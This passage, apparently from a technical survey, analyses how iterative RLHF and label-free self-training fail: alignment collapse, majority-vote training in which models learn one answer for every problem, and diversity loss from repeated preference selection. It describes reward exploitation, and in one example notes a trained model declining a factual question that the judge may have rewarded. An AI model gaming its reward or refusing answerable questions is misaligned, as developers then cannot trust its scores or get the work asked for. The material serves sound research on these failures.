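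The theory is also compatible with the disappearing gap between chosen and rejected answers. A model that gives one answer a probability of 96% will write that answer twice in about 92% of pairs, so few pairs contain different answers to compare. Fu and colleagues interpret this concentration as stability, while Wang and colleagues interpret it as the end of useful training.

### Alignment collapse

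Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a failure they call alignment collapse, which can occur even when the labels are perfect. The policy learns to give answers that the reward model overrates. The developer then retrains the reward model on those answers, which can strengthen the error. Alignment collapse comes from optimizing the policy for a high score, whereas sampling error alone can cause model collapse.

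It may seem impossible for correct labels to strengthen an error. A small example, adapted from a linear model that the researchers analyse, shows how it happens. Suppose an answer's quality depends on its amounts of detail and emojis. The ideal answer has three units of detail and no emojis, and its quality is 10. Other answers have a quality of $10e^{-0.3 s}$, where $s$ is the squared distance from the ideal. The reward model can only add up the two features, with one weight for each:

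$$r = w_1 \times \text{detail} + w_2 \times \text{emojis}$$

The reward model starts with weights of 0.3 for detail and 0.1 for emojis, so it wrongly gives some credit for emojis. A penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared amounts of detail and emojis stands in for the KL penalty. The policy's best answer then has 1.5 units of detail and 0.5 of emojis, five times each weight. Its true quality is 4.7, but the reward model predicts only 0.5.

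Retraining the reward model on the true quality raises its prediction. The training data contains only this one kind of answer, so it doesn't show which feature made the answer good, and retraining raises both weights in proportion. The policy then adds more detail and more emojis, still in a three-to-one ratio. Quality rises to a peak of 7.6, then falls as the answers become too long and too full of emojis. The loop settles at 4.1 units of detail and 1.4 of emojis, with a quality of 3.8.

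At that point the reward model also predicts 3.8. Its predictions are correct for every answer the policy writes, so more correct labels on those answers would not change it. But it is still wrong about answers the policy never writes. An answer with the same amount of detail and only 0.4 units of emojis would have a quality of 6.6, but the reward model would predict 3.5.

In this theory, the reward model learns from true quality, which is better information than any human rater can provide. Human labels alone therefore don't rule out alignment collapse. To rule it out, the labels must cover answers that differ in the right ways, and the reward model must be able to represent what it learns from them.

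Gauthier and colleagues tested both conditions in a simulation with a small neural network as the reward model. The policy first approached the ideal answer and then drifted away. Using a much larger network mostly removed the problem. Keeping up to 500 recent answers for retraining, rather than 1, didn't reliably help, but keeping every answer since the start did. This result agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that a reward model should learn from the labels of all rounds, and may explain why they saw retraining help even though it can fail under this theory.

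### The missing term

Standard training treats the reward model as fixed while the policy learns. In reality, the policy's answers become the reward model's next training data. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the RLHF objective for a policy with parameters $\theta$ and a reward model with parameters $\phi$, and let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the reward model that results from retraining on that policy's answers. The full effect of a change in the policy is

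$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term on the right. Gauthier and colleagues call the other one parameter steering, because it measures how the policy's answers shift the reward model and how that shift changes the policy's later scores. Including it is equivalent to giving each answer an adjusted reward:

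$$\tilde{r}(x, y) = r_{\phi^*}(x, y) + \left\langle \bar{g}_r,\, \mathcal{I}(x, y) \right\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}(x, y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters if retraining gave slightly more weight to answer $y$, and $\bar{g}_r$ is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score. Their product is positive if training on the answer would raise the policy's future scores and negative if it would lower them.

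Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model. The researchers' simplified version considers only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score. For a reward model trained to minimise squared error, the correction is

$$-\left(r_\phi(x, y) - U(x, y)\right) \left\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x, y)\right\|^2$$

where $U$ is the true quality and the squared gradient measures how easily training can change the score. Overrated answers lose reward and underrated ones gain it. In the emoji example, the answer with fewer emojis would receive a bonus, because its quality is 6.6 and its score only 3.5. In the neural network simulation, this correction brought the policy close to the ideal answer.

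The simplified version may be safer than the exact term, which gives a bonus to any answer that raises future scores. If the reward model is limited, those answers could include some that make it less accurate. The derivation also assumes that the reward model has a single best setting of its parameters. That assumption failed at all 81 points the researchers checked in their simulation, but the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the more exact one.

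Developers use a reward model because they don't know the true quality of every answer, so Gauthier and colleagues also estimate the reward model's error by comparing two successive versions. If the latest update lowered an answer's score, the reward model was probably overrating that answer and may still overrate it.

### The test on Llama 3.2 1B

The researchers tried both corrections on a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B. In each of 500 steps, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt. The standard method chose the answer with the highest reward, while the other two methods added a correction to the reward before choosing. All three then trained the model to imitate the chosen answer. A frozen copy of Llama 3.2 1B, called the "oracle", supplied the labels for retraining the reward model. Qwen3.5-9B judged the finished models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built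 around common misconceptions.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the oracle, against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction without the oracle, against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Correction using the oracle, against correction without it | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The correction that a developer could use in practice had only a small advantage. The one-sided p-value for that advantage was 0.029, and each model was trained only once, so another run might give a different result. All three models scored about the same on general knowledge tests.

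The larger advantage may have a simpler explanation. The oracle scored an answer's quality by its probability under the frozen Llama model. The first correction used the oracle's scores for all eight candidates, whereas standard training received a label only for the chosen one. The correction may have worked mainly by keeping the policy close to its starting point, much as a KL penalty does. Choosing answers by the oracle's score alone would test this, but the researchers don't report such a run.

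The experiment also doesn't compare any of the models with the original Llama, so it can't show whether standard training had made the model worse or whether alignment collapse had occurred. Part of the improvement may have come from the model becoming more cautious. Asked which vaccines permanently change a person's DNA, the standard model correctly answered that none do, while the model trained with the oracle's correction declined to answer. The judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods, which could favour a model that avoids the question.

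## When a model's own agreement or confidence serves as the label

Some self-training methods use no judge and take only the questions from outside the model. Some of these methods give an answer a reward of 1 if it matches the most common final answer among the model's samples and 0 if it doesn't. Others base the reward on the model's confidence.

Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, but they are relevant to alignment because the problems have known answers. Researchers can hide the answers during training and still count the wrong labels at each step. They can't do this when a model scores its own open-ended answers, such as advice, because there are no known correct answers to check the scores against.

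### How a small lead grows

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to a question 40% of the time, the right answer 35% of the time and various other answers 25% of the time. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, put the majority reward into the formula for the optimal policy in RLHF, with the current model as the reference. If the majority answer has probability $p$, a full round of training changes it to

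$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1 - p)}$$

This multiplies the answer's odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, the factor is about 2.7.

| Round | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The reward depends only on which answer leads, so if the right answer had started at 40% and the wrong one at 35%, the right answer would have reached 93% instead.

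He et al. prove that the leading answer's probability approaches one if that answer wins every vote and every update raises its probability. In practice, each update moves the model only part of the way to the optimum, and a vote among a few samples may not pick the leading answer. In the example, the right answer would win the first vote about 44% of the time with eight samples and about a third of the time with 64, assuming the other answers rarely repeat. A larger vote picks the leading answer more reliably, which helps only if that answer is right.

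### Rewards for confidence

He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, which has about 17,000 math problems, and tuned the settings separately for each reward. All the rewards concentrated the model's probabilities, but training failed in different ways.

| Reward | What it favours | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Slow decline |
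| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | A high product of token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability | Likely tokens, averaged over the answer | Repetitive text |
| Low entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetitive text |

Multiplying token probabilities favours short answers, because every extra token lowers the product. Averaging the log-probabilities removes this penalty but rewards padding. For example, 100 tokens with a probability of 80% each have an average log-probability of −0.22. Adding 900 repeated tokens with a probability of 99% each raises the average to −0.03 without improving the reasoning.

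### Early gains and later collapse

Majority voting often works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used majority votes as labels to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH, a set of school competition problems, and on the harder DAPO set. Early in training, the model improved about as much as one trained on the correct answers. On DAPO, its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, because it had learned to give the same final answer to every problem, which guarantees a unanimous vote.

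He and colleagues saw the same pattern in the smaller Qwen3 model. On three sets of competition problems, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on correct answers. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising. Across the five rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

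To see how training affected answers to individual problems, researchers trained the model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH, using average log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and training only made the model more confident in it. Of the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

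Several of these papers use the term "model collapse", but the cause differs from the sampling error that Shumailov and colleagues studied. Here, the reward pushes the policy towards agreement, and the policy collapses by exploiting that reward. This is closer to mode collapse, so the theory about replacing and accumulating data doesn't predict when it will happen.

### Small training sets are safer

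Label-free training was less likely to collapse with fewer problems, although model collapse theory generally favours larger samples. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the smaller runs with three random seeds, and training collapsed in every run with 512 problems but in none with 32.

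The batch size was 32, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest, which means repetition doesn't explain the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that the model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set forces it to change its general behaviour. The KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

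Small sets remained safe even when nearly all the labels were wrong. He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model strongly favoured a wrong answer. At most one or two labels were correct in the early steps, and none after step 100. The model still improved on two outside tests of competition mathematics.

That result is hard to interpret because Qwen models can improve even when rewards are unrelated to correctness, perhaps by learning to present answers in the expected format. In another experiment, training on single problems with mostly wrong labels corrected the model's answers to two other problems. However, these were the same two problems that training on them directly had corrected, so they were unusually easy to correct.

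### The starting model and the subject

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tested Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. With 1,024 training problems, majority voting helped only a Qwen model that had already received extra training on mathematics, and that model improved on both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B improved on science at first but collapsed to a single output after 500 steps. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

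They also tested wrong labels by replacing some correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Most models tolerated having up to 30% of the labels replaced. Qwen models on mathematics and science still improved with 70% replaced, but Llama on those subjects and Qwen on graph puzzles did worse once half or more were wrong. The outcome therefore depended on the model and the subject as well as the share of wrong labels.

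Rahman and colleagues link these differences to how a model reaches its answers. When trained on eight mathematics problems with correct labels, Llama 3.2 3B neared its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved more on new problems. Llama's reasoning often didn't support its correct answers, which suggests memorisation. Its answers were also more varied than Qwen's, so variety alone was a poor sign of healthy training.

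He and colleagues also found large differences between models. On DAPO, the votes of the Llama 3.1 8B base model failed by step 40 and those of Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A 1.5B Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning kept rewarding answers correctly more than 80% of the time. They propose using the time to collapse to predict how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct answers. Across seven models, this test predicted those gains well and used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training.

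They say this test needs no correct answers, but they define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, and measuring that accuracy requires an answer key. A developer would need some labelled problems or another sign of collapse.

Label-free training may succeed by making a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* reports three rounds of self-training with Gemma 3 4B on a puzzle dataset. The share of single attempts that were correct rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share of puzzles with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

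### A shared direction can cause collapse

The worked example explains why a model becomes confident in a wrong answer, but not why it would give the same answer to every problem. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, October 2026) proposes an explanation that also accounts for the effect of dataset size.

In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of answering + to problem $i$ are

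$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

where $u_i$ affects only that problem, $v$ affects all the problems, and $\lambda$ measures the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, $v$ might represent a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

Suppose half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, so that their effects on $v$ cancel. If a random disturbance then shifts $v$ slightly towards +, the lead grows on problems that already leaned towards + and shrinks on the others. While the model's answers are still split, a larger lead strengthens a problem's effect on $v$ under the majority reward, so the effects no longer cancel. The net effect moves $v$ further towards +, and the imbalance grows.

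With three samples per problem, this growth stops once the favourite answers have probabilities above about 79%. Beyond that point, a larger lead weakens the push. The outcome depends on whether the individual problems reach this level before the shared bias takes over. In a set of $N$ problems, each $u_i$ receives only $1/N$ of the training signal, while $v$ receives all of it. With more problems, each one takes longer to settle and the bias has more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

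$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 \ln\left[F^\star / F(a)\right]}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the initial disturbance, $a$ is the starting confidence in log-odds, $F(a)$ is the average push at that confidence, and $F^\star$ is the largest possible push.

A numerator of about 2.6 fitted the simulation results. If $\lambda = 0.1$ and each favourite answer starts at 62%, the formula gives a limit of about 510 problems, close to the simulated 536. Doubling $\lambda$ cuts the limit to roughly a quarter. The limit at $\lambda = 0.1$ resembles the threshold He and colleagues found, but nobody has measured $\lambda$ in their language model, so the match could be a coincidence.

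Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network used in language models, to decide which half of a six-digit input had the larger sum. A version built without the shared direction never collapsed. Adding the direction back caused collapse, which became more likely as the shared effect grew stronger. These results are good evidence that the mechanism can operate in a trained network.

Predicting when collapse would occur was harder. A simulation based on each network before training predicted the outcome correctly in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse, though it ranked the risks well. One network that was safe according to the theory collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

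### Wrong votes can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) ask in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* why training on majority votes works as well as it does when many votes are wrong. They compare gradients, the directions in which different labels would change a model's parameters.

Each update combines the gradients from many problems, so a wrong label has little effect on the model's answer to its own problem. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the researchers estimated that the combined update would still make the correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

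Whether the wrong labels do harm depends on whether their errors point in the same direction. The researchers measure misdirection, $R$, as the size of the sideways part of the update compared with the update from correct labels. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the $B$ problems in a batch have wrong labels,

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\, \frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2} \cdot \frac{1 + (\varepsilon B - 1)\rho_e}{1 + (B - 1)\rho_g}$$

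Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and of the correct gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely each set aligns across problems.

Suppose half the labels are wrong, the two sizes are equal and $\rho_g = 0.02$. If the errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$), $R$ is 0.29 with 256 problems and 0.10 with 2,560. If the errors are as closely aligned as the correct gradients ($\rho_e = 0.02$), $R$ is 0.54 with 256 problems and 0.50 with 2,560. Larger batches average out unrelated errors but not shared ones. The same difference between random and systematic errors arises with human and AI preference labels.

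The researchers tested this by giving different rewards to the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The table gives the cosine between each reward's update and the update from correct labels, where 1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite directions. The correction for sampling noise can push an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Rewards that were wrong | Agreement with correct labels |
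|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Correct labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Correct labels, flipped by answer length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Correct labels, flipped by answer length | 31.4% | −0.129 |
| A trained reward model | Not applicable | 0.982 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for length | Not applicable | 0.969 |

The length-based flips rewarded the shortest wrong answers and penalised the longest right ones. With 20.4% of the rewards wrong, random errors left the direction intact, but errors that followed this same rule across problems nearly destroyed the useful signal. An AI judge with a consistent length bias could do similar damage.

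Majority-vote labels updated all five Qwen and Llama models tested in almost the same direction as correct labels. But 20 training steps raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer on 500 MATH problems from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority labels and to 84.5% with correct labels. Doubling the batch size didn't close an earlier gap, so the short-term comparison of updates leaves out something that matters over a whole run.

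### Where the two explanations conflict

Both explanations start from the fact that problems share parameters, so a label's effect depends on the other problems. Both also predict that errors are dangerous when they push every answer in the same direction. They differ on whether a model that starts without such errors will develop them.

Wilson and colleagues found almost no shared direction in the errors within a batch. Between training steps 3 and 11, errors from different steps had an average cosine similarity of 0.030, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for correct labels, so the errors added up slightly faster than they would by chance. Under Ding's theory, even a tiny shared bias can grow if enough problems remain undecided.

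| Change | Ding's prediction | Prediction by Wilson and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More problems in the training set | Greater risk of collapse | New and varied problems should help errors cancel | He and colleagues saw collapse with 512 or more |
| Repeating the same problems | Safe if there are few of them | Errors may accumulate | 32 problems repeated 600 times caused no collapse |
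| More problems in each update | Little effect | Less misdirection, with diminishing returns | No direct test of collapse in a language model |
| More samples per problem | Slightly larger safe training set | No specific prediction | Increasing samples from 8 to 32 sped up collapse |

The results on dataset size favour Ding's theory. They don't disprove the account of Wilson and colleagues, who predict that repeated errors would make majority labels worse than correct ones, not that the model would give the same answer to every question. The result on the number of samples fits Ding's theory less well, but it is about how quickly a model collapses, while the theory is about whether it does.

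Both explanations could be right about different stages of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 26 steps and measured gradients up to step 20, whereas the most stable run by He and colleagues lasted about 1,000 steps. To test this, researchers could measure gradients from the start of training until collapse, using sets of 128 and 512 problems. If Ding is right, the errors should begin to align before accuracy falls, and only in the larger set.

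### Stopping early and choosing the problems

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the collapse. In the experiments by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy on several test sets peaked at almost the same step. Holding out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with correct answers, was enough to find that step, so the method still needs a few labels. In alignment training, a small set of human judgements could be used the same way, although human preferences would give a noisier signal.

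A developer can also train only on the few problems that the model needs to solve. In a study by He and colleagues, training on the 40 problems of a 2023 mathematics competition improved accuracy on those problems and on another competition, without collapse. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on 30 competition problems, it did only modestly better than a majority vote by the untrained model. Training also made the model give the same response to nearly every problem each time, so further voting could not correct its answers.

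Another option is to train on easier problems. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO on which the untrained model's samples agreed most often, a selection that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Over three passes, training on this subset avoided collapse and performed about as well as training on the whole set with correct answers. This result fits Ding's prediction that confident models are more stable. It also fits the worked example if the model's most common answer is more often right on easy problems.

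### Fixed labels and other rewards

Shafayat and colleagues also took the majority labels from the untrained model and kept them fixed, so the policy could no longer change its labels by changing its answers. This made training much more stable, and the results were similar to those from updated labels.

Wilson and colleagues found that, at step 20, labels from the untrained model were almost as accurate as current labels but delivered only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current labels. The two findings are compatible because fixed labels may slow learning, which matters in a short run, while preventing the feedback that ruins a long run.

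Other methods change the reward. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoVo, which checks which of the sampled final answers the model finds most likely after each reasoning step. CoVo rewards a solution if the model consistently finds that solution's own final answer most likely, and adds a bonus for exploring less likely steps. Llama 3.2 3B scored 51.2% on 500 problems from MATH after training with CoVo, compared with 51.8% after reinforcement learning with a reward based on the correct answers. But CoVo relies on the model's own probabilities, so it could reward consistent reasoning towards a wrong answer.

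*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) penalises overconfident answers and gives less credit to problems on which the samples disagree. In the worked example, the wrong answer leads by only five percentage points, so such a method could reduce the reward for that answer. It would be less effective against a wrong answer that nearly every sample supports.

Ding tested a bonus for keeping the overall mix of answers balanced. In the simple simulation, the bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the small Transformer, the answers stayed balanced but accuracy still fell to chance, because the network settled on another shared pattern unrelated to the task. A developer who monitors only the variety of answers would miss this failure.

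### Better preparation before self-training

Before training the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on majority votes, Rahman and colleagues trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then fine-tuned it on about 43,500 problems with written reasoning. The resulting model improved under majority voting, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version did not. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning failed as preparation, even after the extra mathematical text.

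This preparation still needs reliable outside labels, but at an earlier stage, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Rewards from outside the model, such as the results of running code, also avoid the problem, because the model can't make a wrong program pass a sound test by becoming more confident in it.

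## How repeated selection by one preference reduces diversity

A model can lose variety even when every label is accurate. If people pick the outputs they like and developers train the next model on those picks, the preferred kinds of output become more common each round and the rest become rarer. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analyse this process mathematically in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their example is the image generator Midjourney, which produces four images per request. Users enlarge the one they like best, and developers can train later models on a public dataset of the enlarged images.

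### How a slight preference compounds

In the analysis, the current model produces $K$ candidates and a selector picks one. The probability of picking a candidate is proportional to $e^r$, where $r$ is its reward, which extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The next model learns the distribution of the picks. As $K$ grows, the update approaches

$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p_t}\left[e^{r(x')}\right]}$$

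Each round multiplies every output's probability by the exponential of its reward, then divides the results by their sum so that they add up to one.

Suppose two styles start out equally common and one has a reward 0.1 higher. A person comparing the two once would choose the preferred style only 52.5% of the time. Each round of selection multiplies the ratio of the preferred style to the other by about 1.105, so after 50 rounds the ratio is about 148 to one, and the preferred style has a 99.3% share. With only two candidates per choice, the change is about half as fast, and the preferred style reaches about 93% after 50 rounds.

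After $t$ rounds, an output's probability is proportional to $p_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$. This is the optimal RLHF policy with $\beta = 1/t$, so 50 rounds of picking and imitating give the same result as one RLHF run with a very weak KL penalty of 0.02.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, over repeated rounds of selection and retraining, the average of $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward, rises to its maximum and the variance of $e^r$ falls to zero. The model converges to its starting distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward. The proof assumes that the reward is fixed and bounded, that the starting model gives some probability to the best outputs, and that each new model reproduces the selected distribution exactly. Because the last assumption rules out the sampling error that makes rare outputs disappear by chance, selection alone causes the loss of diversity in this proof.

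Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions. If selectors cared only whether an arithmetic answer was correct, every way of explaining the correct answer would survive. If they also had a slight preference for one style of explanation, the others would eventually disappear.

The researchers tested the theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and the researchers kept 2,500, using a classifier in place of human selectors. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model generated almost only aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes' shares of the images still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others. A reward can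 therefore reduce diversity in a trait that nobody meant to select for.

### Adding original data

Keeping original data in every round limits the narrowing. Let $s$ be the share of selected synthetic data. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if $s < 1/K$, the KL divergence from the original distribution never exceeds

$$\log \frac{1 - s}{1 - sK}$$

With four candidates per choice, this guarantee requires more than three-quarters of the data to be original. In practice, less may be enough. In the two-style example with many candidates, if half of each round's data is original and split evenly between the styles, the preferred style's share levels off at 52.5%. If 10% is original, it levels off at about 69%. In the image experiment, a mix of two-thirds original and one-third selected data kept the classes roughly equal while the average reward still rose.

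Alignment developers may not want to preserve the original distribution, because it includes the unhelpful and harmful answers that selection is meant to remove. They would instead need reference data that are varied but already acceptable.

### Human labels also reduce variety

The theorem applies whether a person or a program makes the choices, so a loss of diversity after preference training is not enough to show that synthetic labels did harm. Researchers would need to compare it with the loss under human labels.

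Human preferences can reduce variety in a single round too, because training can make a model almost certain to produce what the majority prefers. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, trained a Mistral 7B model with DPO on Anthropic's human-labelled dialogues and asked it for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative. Both of their sample stories are about a doctor named Amelia caring for her sick father.

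Human raters also seem to prefer typical text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that annotators favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn the bias, and more labels wouldn't remove it.

Causes other than preference labels may also reduce diversity. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), one study found that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40 to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. Another study traced a recurring story pattern involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that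 the largest loss comes during SFT in some model families and during DPO in others, and that some models are more varied than the data they should match. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) also attributes a loss of variety to instruction training.

### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) describes a distortion that remains even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In its extreme form, called preference collapse, the policy nearly always gives one answer although raters are divided. The paper attributes the distortion to the KL penalty, which keeps the policy's output probabilities close to the reference model's.

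Suppose raters prefer answer A to answer B 70% of the time, but the reference model writes B 99 times as often as A. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy writes A only 2.3% of the time, so the answer most raters prefer almost disappears. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A 98% of the time, and B almost disappears instead. Some value of $\beta$ in between would give 70% for this pair but the wrong share for other pairs.

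Xiao and colleagues' correction replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for unlikely answers:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's entropy, so this objective rewards variety as well as quality. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $e^r$, which produces the 70:30 split regardless of the probabilities the reference model assigns.

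Applying the correction directly produced unnatural text, because nearly all possible strings of words are meaningless and the objective gives each of them some probability. The perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter model rose from about 7 to more than 2,300. The researchers therefore applied the bonus only to answers that were likely enough under the reference model, and kept the KL penalty for the rest.

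This version reduced the mismatch between the policy's preferences and the reward model's by 29% in Llama 2 7B and 41% in the smaller model. But Llama's output became less varied, with entropy falling from 1.05 to 0.79, and its answers became more than twice as long. The mismatch measure compares the probabilities of two particular texts. A model can express the same opinion in thousands of wordings, so the measure is weak evidence of how often the model expresses each opinion.

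Slocum and colleagues keep the reference model but split the KL penalty into two parts with separate weights. One part, with weight $\alpha$, rewards entropy, and the other, with weight $\beta$, favours answers that the reference model finds likely. If raters choose an answer with probability $p$ over its only alternative, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\, p^{1/\alpha}$$

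With $\alpha = 1$ and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, an 80:20 split among raters stays 80:20 in the policy. In the paper's experiments, an $\alpha$ between 1 and the value that gives ordinary DPO worked best. The paper suggests that some disagreement among raters is random error, which a policy that favours the majority filters out instead of reproducing it.

### What a single AI judge adds

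An AI judge that agrees with the majority of people can still reduce a model's diversity faster than human raters would, because it is more consistent. Suppose human raters choose style A 60% of the time, which implies a reward gap of about 0.41. Under the many-candidate update, A then grows from half of the outputs to 99% in 12 rounds. With an AI judge that chooses A 95% of the time, the gap is 2.9 and A passes 99% in two rounds. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of RLAIF's success to this consistency, which removes disagreement between annotators. Removing disagreement helps when it comes from error, but discards information when it reflects different tastes. Constitutional AI limited the feedback model's probabilities to between 40 and 60%, which had the useful side effect of capping the gap that any one label could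 imply at 0.41.

A single judge also applies the same preferences to all the data it labels. One human rater may like bullet points and another may dislike them, but each labels only part of the data. A judge that slightly favors bullet points does so for every answer, whether the prompt asks for travel advice or a eulogy. If several developers use the same judge, their models may also become more alike.

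However, standard RLHF also turns many people's choices into one score, because it trains a single reward model on all the labels. Variety among raters therefore protects the model only if the training method preserves that variety.

### Few direct comparisons

Researchers have rarely compared the diversity of outputs from models trained on human preferences and on AI preferences. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, say it is unknown whether synthetic preferences worsen the loss of diversity. They tested five pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, before and after preference training. In one test, a model played 150 people and named the colour it associated with each of 199 words. In another, it judged which animals or politicians were most alike. The researchers then measured how much the simulated people differed.

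No model was as diverse as real people, and the preference-trained models were generally less diverse than their counterparts without preference training. Four of the five preference-trained models learned from AI feedback, and one, Llama 2 Chat, learned from human feedback. Llama 2 Chat was compared with a base model, so that comparison also includes the effect of instruction training. The study shows that diversity often falls after preference training with AI feedback, but it can't show whether human feedback would have preserved more of it.

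*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that a method that also rewards novelty produced more varied output than standard RLHF, both on summaries, using human labels, and on general instructions, using AI labels. On summaries, the improvement was 6 to 18%, depending on the model. Because the tasks differ, the results don't isolate the effect of the labels.

Lee and colleagues changed only the labels and kept the same answers, which would be a suitable design for studying diversity, but they reported results on quality and harmlessness. Repeating their experiment and sampling many answers to each prompt would allow a direct comparison of diversity under human and AI labels. The AI labels should come from a single judge in one version and a varied panel in another, to separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of using one set of preferences.

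### Alternating between several preferences

Selection need not reduce a model to one kind of output if the selectors want different things. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, change one step in the loop. For each choice, a random draw decides which of two rewards applies, $r_1$ with probability $q$ or $r_2$ with probability $1-q$. With many candidates, the update is

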